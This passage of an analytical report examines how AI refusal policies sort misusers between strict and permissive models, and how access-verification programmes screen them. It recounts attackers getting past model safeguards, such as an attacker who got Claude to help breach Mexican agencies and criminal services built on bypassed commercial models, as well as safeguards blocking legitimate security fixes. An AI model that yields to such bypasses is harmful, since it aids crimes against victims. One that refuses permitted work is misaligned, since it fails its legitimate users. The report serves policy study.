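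The theory of sorting predicts that misusers will go to more trouble than others to avoid refusals. Voting on Chatbot Arena takes almost no effort, so a vote shows which answer a person prefers but not how much trouble the person would take to get it. The voters had also chosen to visit a site for comparing models, and some who typed alarming prompts may just have wanted to see what the models would do.

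### Which models get the risky prompts?

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same site to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. It relies on a discrete choice model, a standard economic tool for inferring what people value from the options they pick. Users in this model decide whether to write a safe or a risky prompt and which AI model gives the best answer, given that it might refuse.

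Researchers found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more often. Those refusals let open-source models compete for risky prompts despite their lower-quality answers. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models could gain an even larger share.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 10 to users and an open model's are worth 6. Neither refuses safe prompts, but the proprietary model refuses 60% of risky ones and the open model refuses 10%. The average value v of sending a prompt to a model is

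v = (1 − r) × q

where r is the refusal rate and q is the quality of the answers. For a risky prompt, v is 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the proprietary model and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on the open one, so the worse model becomes the better choice. Because tastes vary, some people will still choose the other model. A common way to allow for this, the logit formula, gives the open model's share of each type of prompt:

share = e^v(open) / (e^v(open) + e^v(proprietary))

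The table assumes that one prompt in ten is risky.

| Refusal rate for risky prompts | Open model's share of risky prompts | Open model's share of all prompts | Risky share of the open model's prompts | Risky prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary 60%, open 10% | 80% | 9.6% | 83% | 80% |
| Both 60% | 17% | 3.3% | 51% | 40% |
| Both 10% | 3% | 1.9% | 14% | 90% |

When both models follow the same policy, whether strict or loose, people choose between them largely on quality, and the open model loses most of its users. One company then has more of the market, and risky prompts are less concentrated among the open model's users.

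Of the two common policies, the strict one halves the number of risky prompts answered, while the loose one increases it. Kireyev and Vitorino describe a frontier of policies on which a regulator can't make the market safer without making it more concentrated.

A uniform policy would be hard to impose. A regulator could require companies to train their models to the same standard, but people could still alter an open-weight model after its release. The models with the lowest refusal rates would then remain available for risky prompts.

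The estimates also rest on the large assumption that people's votes predict which models they would use. Nobody in the data chose a permissive model, because LMArena assigns the models and hides their names until after the vote. The market shares are therefore a prediction of what people would choose if they acted on the preferences they showed there. In practice, prices, habits and the trouble of opening another account would slow switching.

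A risky prompt is one that a model might refuse, whether or not it is misuse. The category includes the jokes and gaming questions in Pasch's data, as well as requests from security testers and novelists. It can also miss misuse, because a fraudster's request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks safe. Kireyev and Vitorino's result supports the claim that refusals push some demand towards open models, but it can't show whether the people who move are more dangerous than those who stay.

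### The comparison that nobody has made

Researchers would need to measure misuse the same way on strict and permissive models to find out whether it concentrates among users of the permissive ones. The 25% figure for malicious applications has no counterpart for applications built on strict models. The gap would be very large if reviewers using the same definition found that 1% of those applications were malicious, but small if they found 20%.

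*ShareChat*, by Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a common measure. They collected 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links, and ran two toxic-language classifiers on the messages.

| Chatbot | Users' messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier | Users' messages flagged by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemini | 3.8% | 4.3% |
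| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's classifier ranks Grok's users first for toxicity, which would fit the idea that a looser chatbot attracts more objectionable requests, but Detoxify ranks Claude's users first. The Claude figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 946 conversations, and the ranking also depends heavily on the classifier. Neither classifier measures misuse, since a rude joke can count as toxic and a polite request for help with a fraud may not. People also rarely publish links to conversations in which they plan a crime, and none of the five chatbots is an uncensored model.

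A company that sells both strict and permissive models could produce much better evidence. Venice offers both on one service, and OpenRouter already runs a classifier on prompts to many kinds of models. Either company could have reviewers judge a random sample of customers' requests without knowing which model received them. It could also check whether individual customers send their harmful requests to the uncensored models and everything else to the strict ones.

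Even this comparison would leave out people who run models at home, who may differ from paying customers. It would also need an accurate measure of how often strict models are misused. That rate is unlikely to be close to zero, because criminals still use mainstream models.

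## Do users with harmful aims leave the strict models?

Some users with harmful aims leave the strict models, but many stay. Security companies, AI companies and academics who read criminal forums have all found criminals using mainstream models that often refuse their requests. Permissive models are therefore unlikely to have nearly all of the misusers, though they could still have a higher misuse rate, because mainstream models have far more innocent users.

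### Criminal services that run on mainstream models

Criminals can buy chatbots whose sellers promise no refusals. Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed this market for the security company Trend Micro at the end of 2025 in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. They found that most of the services were commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT with their safeguards bypassed, and that none ran on a model criminals had built. A service called Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what it described as an uncensored model on its own computers, but Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that it was passing requests to mainstream models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) confirms that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. This finding is more credible because Google had little to gain from linking its own model to a criminal tool.

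Buyers often can't tell what they are paying for. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia examined the leaked code of one "hacker AI". The product was an open-weight Mistral model instructed to act as if it had no restrictions, and it mostly summarised public articles about security. Some of its advertised attack features didn't exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

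As with Akerlof's used cars, sellers have little reason to offer a good criminal chatbot if buyers can't tell it from a fake. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of decline, with criminals losing interest in such chatbots after finding them technically weak. Ciancaglini and Sancho, however, saw the market as still thriving but consolidated around a few sellers. There was certainly demand at one point, since a breach of the criminal chatbot WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers.

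The most independent evidence comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They collected 97,895 cybercrime forum discussions that touched on AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. Forum members mostly used mainstream products. Interest in chatbots made for crime fell from early 2024, and members talked instead about getting around the safeguards of ordinary models. In a further sample that ran to July 2026, Claude spread rapidly among forum members from January, as it did among legitimate programmers.

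Counts of forum mentions support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model in 2025 (6.5 times as often), and mentioned WormGPT far less. But the count includes people who aren't criminals, and some users call every chatbot ChatGPT. CrowdStrike attributes the lead mainly to ChatGPT's general popularity. If, for example, ChatGPT had fifty times as many users as a permissive model but only 6.5 times as many mentions, the permissive model would have almost eight times as many mentions per user.

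### Using several models at once

Many users with harmful aims use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned users who appeared to do this. A Chinese-language group used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malicious software, and also asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In another case, OpenAI shut down an influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic later caught the same operator using its models.

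Some misusers divide their work between models according to what each will accept, as the theory of sorting predicts for people who can use both tiers. EvilTokens is a criminal service that steals business emails and drafts fraudulent payment requests. According to Check Point's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), it writes the fraudulent messages with open-weight Llama models and uses an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks innocent. Strictness may not be the only reason for this division, since the OpenAI model was also better at languages.

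OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who likewise took a refused request elsewhere but kept using ChatGPT for other work. In October 2025 the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from the same user described teams that tried out DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, on their own computers.

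Others combine two strict models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person used Claude to break into nine Mexican government agencies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Investigators recovered 1,088 of the attacker's prompts, which had led Claude to run 5,317 commands. Claude refused at first, but the attacker found a way around its safeguards instead of switching to a model with none.

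### Reports of a move to open-weight models

Unlike some other sources, ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* finds that criminals' preference appears to be shifting from strict models towards uncensored open-weight ones such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These models are less capable, but they behave predictably, and no company can close the user's account. Forum members rank them in long lists. One Russian-speaking member complained that the censorship of GPT models had grown stronger with every update and had made them unusable.

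Some malware also shows signs of having been written with a permissive model. CrowdStrike found two families of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that shared flaws characteristic of code from WormGPT.

Check Point saw growing interest in self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on one's own computers, but little success. In Check Point's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), forum members estimate that a useful unrestricted model costs $5,000 to $50,000 and takes three to twelve months to train. A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". By July, Check Point reported that most of the criminals who had tried self-hosting had gone back to commercial models.

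Some commercial models are stricter than others, however. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 known victims by May 2026, preferred Chinese commercial models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because they refuse less. One member recommended a version of Qwen with its safeguards removed. The group also discussed running its own model but admitted that it didn't know how. Hughes and colleagues found forum members who considered DeepSeek less restricted than American models. So a criminal can switch to a more permissive model and still use one from a mainstream company.

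This may explain much of the apparent disagreement between ReliaQuest and Check Point. Both describe criminals looking for models that refuse less often, and they differ mainly on how many will accept a weaker model in exchange.

### Whom the sources miss

Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives them an incentive to present small experiments as major trends. The incentive probably has more effect on how much criminal AI use they report than on which models they name, since misuse of either a strict or a permissive model can make an alarming story.

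A more serious problem for this question is that misuse of a commercial model is easier to discover than misuse of a model run at home, which no provider monitors. Check Point notes that every operation in its March–April digest came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring. An AI company can also see only its own accounts, so if someone never returns after a refusal, it can't tell whether that person gave up or downloaded an uncensored model.

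Suppose that 1,000 criminals use commercial models and another 1,000 run their own, and that investigators discover 10% of the first group but only 1% of the second. They would know of 100 cases on commercial models and 10 on private ones. Commercial models would account for 91% of the known cases, even though only half of the criminals used them.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) has better evidence of actual use because it draws on prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from criminals' own machines. But the logs come from programs such as Claude Code and Cursor, which rely on models in the cloud, so they can't show how many criminals avoid the cloud altogether.

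Forum posts also cover people who use private models, but posting about a model doesn't show that someone uses it, and the people who post may be unusual. Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join, and Check Point adds that the most capable attackers leave few traces on such forums. Several independent sources have found criminals using strict models. This establishes that many do, but nobody can yet estimate what share of all misusers they are.

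### Why a strict model can be worth more

A misuser, like any other user, weighs how useful a model's answers are against how often it refuses. In the worked example, the strict tier refuses 60% of misusers' requests and the permissive tier refuses none, so a permissive model needs to be only 40% as useful as the strict one for misusers to prefer it. Open-weight models probably meet that standard for many tasks, so a difference in quality alone doesn't explain why so many criminals stay with strict models.

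Users with harmful aims may stay with strict models partly because those models refuse them less often than the example assumes. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly used AI for ordinary programming and for producing text in bulk. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests, but much of what banned users asked for was translation, website building or code that could equally have been innocent.

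Suppose that only a quarter of a misuser's requests look harmful and that the strict tier refuses 60% of those, or 15% of the misuser's requests overall. In the worked example, 150 of the 1,000 misusers would then choose the permissive tier, rather than 600. That tier's misuse rate would be 0.76%, still about nine times the strict tier's, but 85% of misusers would be in the strict tier. More misusers would leave the strict tier if the few requests it refused were the ones that mattered most to the crime.

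The length of the task also matters. When a model works through a task on its own, a mistake at any step can ruin the result, so a small difference in reliability per step matters more as the task gets longer. In the invented example below, the strict model refuses 60% of harmful tasks outright and gets each step right 95% of the time on the rest. The permissive model accepts every task and gets each step right 80% of the time. The last column shows a permissive model that gets each step right 90% of the time.

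| Steps in the task | Success with strict model | Success with permissive model | Success with improved permissive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 31% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 12% |

The misuser does better with the original permissive model on tasks of up to five steps, and with the strict model on longer tasks, despite its refusals. Someone who wants a threatening message would therefore choose the permissive model, while someone planning a long intrusion would stay with the strict one. The Mexican attacker, who worked with Claude over 34 sessions, fits this pattern.

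The evidence is fairly consistent that commercial models are better than those people can download and run themselves. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that none of the downloadable uncensored models was as powerful as the version of Gemini behind Xanthorox. The makers of RAPTOR, an open-source tool for security researchers, tested how well models write code that exploits a flaw. According to Check Point, commercial models reliably produced usable code for about three cents per flaw, while the makers rated locally run models "often broken".

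If ambitious attackers stay with strict models for this reason, those models could have the few misusers who do the most damage, even if their misuse rate is lower.

### What changes as open-weight models improve

The better permissive model in the table moves the dividing line from six steps to 17. Many misusers who had stayed with the strict model for its quality would then leave. But strict models improve too. If the strict model got 98% of steps right, the line would fall back to 11 steps.

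The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In December 2026, Kommersant reported that the researchers at Positive Technologies and ITMO considered open-weight models comparable to the best models on cybersecurity tasks. The accounts of weak local models by Check Point and by Hughes and colleagues date from the first seven months of 2026, so they may already understate what such models can do.

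Permissive models would become more useful to criminals over time even if their lag behind strict models stayed constant. A fraudster needs only a model that can carry out the fraud, even if better ones exist. ReliaQuest describes criminals looking for the least restrictive model that is good enough and cheap enough. With a lag of three months, an open-weight model could do in April what only strict models could do in January, however much the strict ones had improved by then. The strict models' refusals would then delay any particular crime by a few months, plus the time it takes someone to remove the open model's safeguards and find a computer that can run it.

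The delay can still help. If a model becomes able to find a certain kind of security flaw, a three-month delay gives software companies time to repair many of those flaws before criminals have the same ability. It helps much less against harassment or romance fraud, where victims have nothing comparable to repair.

### Does tightening reduce misuse or move it?

When a provider refuses more requests or closes a permissive tier, users with harmful aims can give up, settle for a strict model or go elsewhere. Criminologists call going elsewhere displacement, and it is the usual objection to restricting anything that people can get from another source.

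Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is seldom complete. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as security cameras and better street lighting. Displacement appeared in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison of overall gains and losses, when crime moved to another area, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

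Those results may not carry over to AI, because a user can switch chatbots within a minute, whereas a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn its streets. Online communities are a closer comparison.

In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of many forums, banned one that mocked fat people and another that was openly racist. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied the effects using more than 100 million posts and comments. More of the forums' members stopped using Reddit than expected without the bans. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful. The study couldn't measure what the people who left did on other sites.

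In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. These were r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Posts, active users and newcomers all fell after the moves, but the users who had moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

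There is less evidence about AI models. The Takaichi campaign and the operator who went from OpenAI to Anthropic are clear cases of displacement, but both involved organised groups with a settled aim. Hughes and colleagues argue that safeguards hold back less committed people. After 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models seldom worked for more than a week. The open-weight models they turned to were slower and worse.

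Hughes and colleagues also found a seller who charged $1 in 2023 to turn a photo of a woman into a nude image. They take such services as a sign that mainstream models were refusing these requests with some success, since few people would pay for what a free chatbot would do. When Grok later made such edits free and easy, users produced them in enormous numbers. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of these services to measure how well safeguards work. A rising price would suggest that the images had become harder to make, although it could also mean that more people wanted them.

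### When closing a permissive tier reduces misuse

The worked example shows how total misuse can fall even though the misuse rate rises in every model that users move to. It has 600 misusers in the permissive tier and 400 in the strict one. Suppose another source also offers an uncensored model with 5,000 users, including 100 misusers. Each misuser makes one harmful request. The strict tier answers 40% of the harmful requests it receives, and the other two models answer all of theirs.

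The provider now closes its permissive tier. Of that tier's 600 misusers, 300 go to the strict tier, 180 move to the uncensored model and 120 give up. Among its 19,490 innocent users, 1,000 move to the uncensored model and the rest go to the strict tier.

| Model | Misusers before | Misuse rate before | Misusers after | Misuse rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tier | 400 | 0.041% | 700 | 0.070% |
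| Permissive tier | 600 | 2.99% | closed | closed |
| Uncensored model elsewhere | 100 | 2.0% | 280 | 4.5% |

The misuse rate rises by about 70% in the strict tier and more than doubles on the uncensored model, but the number of harmful requests answered falls from 860 to 560.

The general condition is simple. Let s be the fraction of the closed tier's misusers who go to the strict tier, and m the fraction who move to an outside model. For every harmful answer these people used to get in the closed tier, let a be the number they now get in the strict tier and b the number they get from the outside model. Closing the tier reduces total misuse if

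s × a + m × b < 1

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, so closing the tier halves the number of harmful answers that its 600 misusers receive. The misuse rates don't appear in the condition. A regulator who saw the uncensored model's misuse rate double could conclude that the closure had failed, even though it had prevented 300 harmful answers.

Closing the tier can still increase total misuse if b is high. People who move to a model that nobody monitors may grow bolder, somewhat as the users of r/The_Donald did. In the example, total misuse would rise if those who moved got more than about 2.7 times as many harmful answers as before. If every misuser moved, any increase in harmful answers per person would raise the total.

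The capability gap lowers b if answers are weighted by how much they help. If people ask as often as before, an outside model whose answers are half as useful has a b of 0.5. ReliaQuest likewise argues that safeguards are worth having even if they only push criminals onto weaker models. As open-weight models catch up, b approaches 1, and closing a permissive tier prevents misuse only insofar as people give up or accept a model that refuses them.

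Innocent users who move can also add to the total number of harmful requests, because some may be tempted by a model that refuses nothing. If 1,000 moved, 30% would each have to make one harmful request to offset the 300 that the closure prevented, which seems unlikely. If 10,000 moved, 3% would be enough. A provider that closes its permissive tier therefore has a reason beyond lost business to care where its legitimate customers go.

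## Can verification keep misusers out of the permissive tier?

A provider can require proof of identity to join its permissive tier, store users' conversations, and ban anyone it catches misusing the model. A security tester loses little by agreeing to these conditions, while a fraudster may prefer to put up with the strict tier's refusals.

Verification can keep many misusers out of the permissive tier, but only if its requirements burden them far more than they burden honest users. Paperwork and waiting burden both groups. The risk of detection falls mainly on misusers, so verification works mostly by raising that risk.

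### How much a gate must cost misusers

In the worked example with a million users, people choose the permissive tier when v × d, the value of avoiding refusals, is greater than the switching cost c. A gate adds another cost, g. It screens users perfectly if two conditions hold:

Honest users still join: v × d > c + g

Misusers stay out: v × d < c + g

Both d and g can differ between the groups. The condition for misusers is hard to meet because they have the most to gain. If everyone values a year of answers at $1,000, avoiding refusals is worth $200 to someone with dual-use work and $600 to a misuser. A verification step that takes $100 worth of everyone's time and trouble therefore has the same effect as making the permissive model's answers worth 10% less. All the ordinary users and half of the dual-use users drop out, but only a sixth of the misusers do, so the tier's misuse rate triples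 to 9%.

Now suppose the gate costs honest users $60 and misusers $540. Ordinary users still stay out, because the tier is worth only $10 a year to them. Thirty percent of the dual-use users and 90% of the misusers who would have joined an open tier also stay out. The table compares the result with the two alternatives, assuming that each user makes one request.

| | Strict tier only | Open menu | Gated menu |
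|---|---|---|---|
| Users of permissive tier | n/a | 20,090 | 7,060 |
| Misusers in permissive tier | n/a | 600 | 60 |
| Misuse rate, permissive tier | n/a | 2.99% | 0.85% |
| Misuse rate, strict tier | 0.10% | 0.041% | 0.095% |
| Share of misusers in strict tier | 100% | 40% | 94% |
| Harmful requests answered | 400 | 760 | 436 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 19,490 | 17,395 | 18,090 |

Compared with offering only the strict tier, the open menu prevents about six false refusals for each extra harmful request that the models answer, and the gated menu prevents about 39. The gated menu helps fewer honest users than the open menu does, but it also leads the models to answer far fewer extra harmful requests.

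The gated tier still has nine times the strict tier's misuse rate, even though it has only 6% of the misusers. The two rates would be equal only if the gate kept out about 99% of the misusers who want to join.

Harmful answers fall from 760 to 436 if the other 540 misusers settle for the strict tier, as the example assumes. If they all moved to an uncensored model that answered everything, the total across the market would be 760 again.

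### What makes the cost unequal

The cost of a gate to a user has two parts:

g = h + q × L

Here h is the hassle of joining, q is the chance that the provider accuses the user of misuse, and L is what the user would then lose. Suppose joining takes $50 worth of effort. An honest user has a 1% chance of a mistaken ban that would cost $1,000, so g is $60. A misuser has a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost $4,900, perhaps because it could lead to prosecution, so g is $540. The hassle is the same for both, so the difference in g comes entirely from q × L.

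Proof of identity raises L, because a banned user can't simply open another account and the police know whom to look for. Stored conversations raise q. Neither measure deters much misuse without the other. A banned user needs little more than a new email address to return if accounts are anonymous. Verified users have little to fear if nobody can find out what they asked. The threat of losing an account also deters only people who value it.

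Inconvenience can sometimes screen people too. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that a welfare programme may benefit from an ordeal, a burden such as a queue or a tedious form that helps nobody directly. If well-paid people lose more by queueing than poor people do, a queue can keep out people who don't need the money. The queue is worthwhile only if the gain from screening outweighs the time everyone wastes in it.

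Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested this idea in Indonesia (*Self-Targeting*, 2016). In some villages, the government automatically checked which households were poor enough for a cash-transfer programme, using a test based on their possessions. In others, households had to apply before taking the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages that required applications. Making it slightly harder to apply, for instance by moving the registration site farther away, did not improve targeting further. The study's estimates suggest that better-off households stayed away largely because they expected to fail the test.

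This suggests that a form for access to a permissive tier can deter misusers if they believe someone will check it. Making the form longer may only drive away honest users. Delay could even favor misusers, since a group planning an intrusion over several months can wait two weeks for approval more easily than a company that is under attack.

### Drivers who agree to monitoring

Some American car insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting the company track their driving for a while. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied one such programme in *Buying Data from Consumers* and found that safer drivers were more likely to accept. Monitoring also led those who accepted to drive about 30% more safely while it lasted. Storing conversations in a permissive tier could similarly keep some misusers out and lead some of those who join to behave better.

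*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), in the French trade magazine LeMagIT, describes Anthropic's programme for security professionals as a similar bargain, in which users accept more monitoring in return for fewer filters. But safe drivers want the insurer to see their data because good driving earns the discount, whereas security researchers get access first and gain nothing further from the provider's records, which may contain valuable secrets. Honest researchers therefore have more reason than safe drivers to refuse monitoring. Even in Jin and Vasserman's study, drivers' reluctance to join kept the insurer's programme much smaller than it could have been.

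### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced its programme for security work in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic was then giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

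By May, OpenAI's programme had three levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly known software flaw. When a user asks for code that demonstrates the flaw, the standard model declines and offers safer help, such as a way to check whether a system needs an update. For a verified user, the model provides the code for testing but won't help use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure, will also help use the code on a live website.

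The levels differ mainly in strictness. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The safeguards still block verified users' requests to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems.

In August OpenAI reorganised the approved levels into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for testing that involves simulated attacks. It also measured how often its models completed requests involving advanced attack techniques, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

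| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes GPT-5.6 Sol's filters, but the model still declines nearly all of these requests. A misuser who got into Blue would get little help with them, so keeping misusers out of Red matters much more. Blue may make a bigger difference to ordinary security work, which this test did not cover.

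OpenAI's current rules make access to Red harder to get, because only organisations can apply for it. Individuals can apply only for Blue, under which OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards. Most individuals therefore can't get a more permissive version of these models. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

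Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI may withdraw approval if they remove the key. Approval doesn't exempt anyone from data storage, and customers may not resell their access or pass it on.

Reduced refusals are also off by default, and users of OpenAI's Codex app can turn them on for a single request. The requests that users send with reduced refusals on are therefore likely to be a small and unusually sensitive part of their traffic.

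### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. In October 2026, the company replaced its single level of access for verified professionals with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
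| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of an established security team or testing business | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and of needs that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

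Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access has stricter requirements, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

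These requirements are close to what the theory recommends. An established firm already has the certificates and clients, so it can easily show them. A criminal starting from nothing would have to run a plausible business for a year and find two qualified testers, or forge documents that Anthropic prefers to check against public registers.

People with professional training may also have better intentions. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that murderous doctors are rare because long medical training also instils a moral code. Doctors also have careers to lose, which could partly explain why so few commit murder. Checking professional certificates would help screen users under either explanation.

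Anthropic requires data storage for everyone in the programme, but organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can use the programme internally without storage. By default, people review the warnings from its automatic monitoring.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or devices, and attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, although that rule stops only misusers who reveal their intent.

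### Similar schemes in biology

Access to permissive models for biology is mostly limited to institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* to life scientists through its own verification programme, which was invitation-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*.

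The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require the customer organisation to police its own staff. It must have a research purpose that fits its mission, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

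The promise to pay raises L for an organisation that has something to lose. A university would take it seriously, but a shell company with no money could sign it without worrying. The promise therefore works best on customers who are probably the safest already, unless OpenAI also checks that applicants are real institutions.

These conditions may suit biology better than cybersecurity. Most people who work with dangerous organisms need a laboratory, and usually an employer who can vouch for them. Much security research needs only a laptop, and many of the people who do it work alone.

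### How misusers can still get in

The simplest way past an identity check is to use someone else's identity. Suppose a misuser in the worked example can buy a verified account for $100 and fears no further consequences, because the account leads back to another person. The gate then costs misusers $100 instead of $540, and 500 of them join. Only 7,000 honest users join, because the gate still costs them $60. The tier's misuse rate is 6.7%, more than twice that of the open menu, and the models answer 700 harmful requests instead of 436.

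The physical keys that OpenAI requires make accounts harder to steal, because a thief can't copy the key over the internet, but they do less to stop a willing seller, who can post the key to the buyer. Anthropic's seat limits address sharing within organisations. An organisation that exceeds its limit on the developer platform loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Only members of the team named in the application may use the two higher tiers, though a firm that looks honest could still put a criminal on that team.

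The price of verified accounts on criminal forums would be a useful measure of how well verification keeps misusers out. A low price would suggest that misusers can get past the identity check cheaply, while a high price would suggest that few people are willing to sell or that buyers expect the account to last long enough to justify it.

Insiders are harder to stop because they pass every check honestly. An employee of a testing firm has the right certificates and a real employer, and an attack on someone else's system may look like the employee's normal work, which lowers q, the chance of detection. But insiders risk their careers as well as prosecution, so L is high. Anthropic requires background checks and company-controlled devices for its two higher tiers. The background checks should help most against people with a known record, and the device requirement against people with no access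 outside working hours.

Restricting access to a few organisations doesn't guarantee that only they will use the model. *Openai daybreak security ai*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was sharing it privately. Although the organisations were few, each could have had many employees and suppliers.

The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, apologised and asked them to verify again. This suggests the process had approved people without a proper check, though those people may well have been honest.

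Misusers can also try again, because Anthropic allows rejected applicants to reapply after seven days. If each review independently caught a misuser 90% of the time, a misuser who applied seven times would have a 52% chance of getting in. In practice the reviews aren't independent, because an identity check lets Anthropic connect a new application to an old one. A misuser with several stolen identities could prevent this.

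### Honest users who stay out

In the worked example, the gate turns away 3,000 people with dual-use work. Real gates also exclude some honest people by rule. An independent tester without an organisation can't get Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record, and a new firm with one employee would struggle to qualify. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region.

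Approved firms have an advantage over the others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of power in the security industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

Other honest users could join but object to the conditions. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed only a one-line fix. The engineer agreed to the fix, but the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer refused to hand over an identity document, have company data stored, and wait days for a possible rejection, and pointed out that criminals can use open-weight models without asking anyone.

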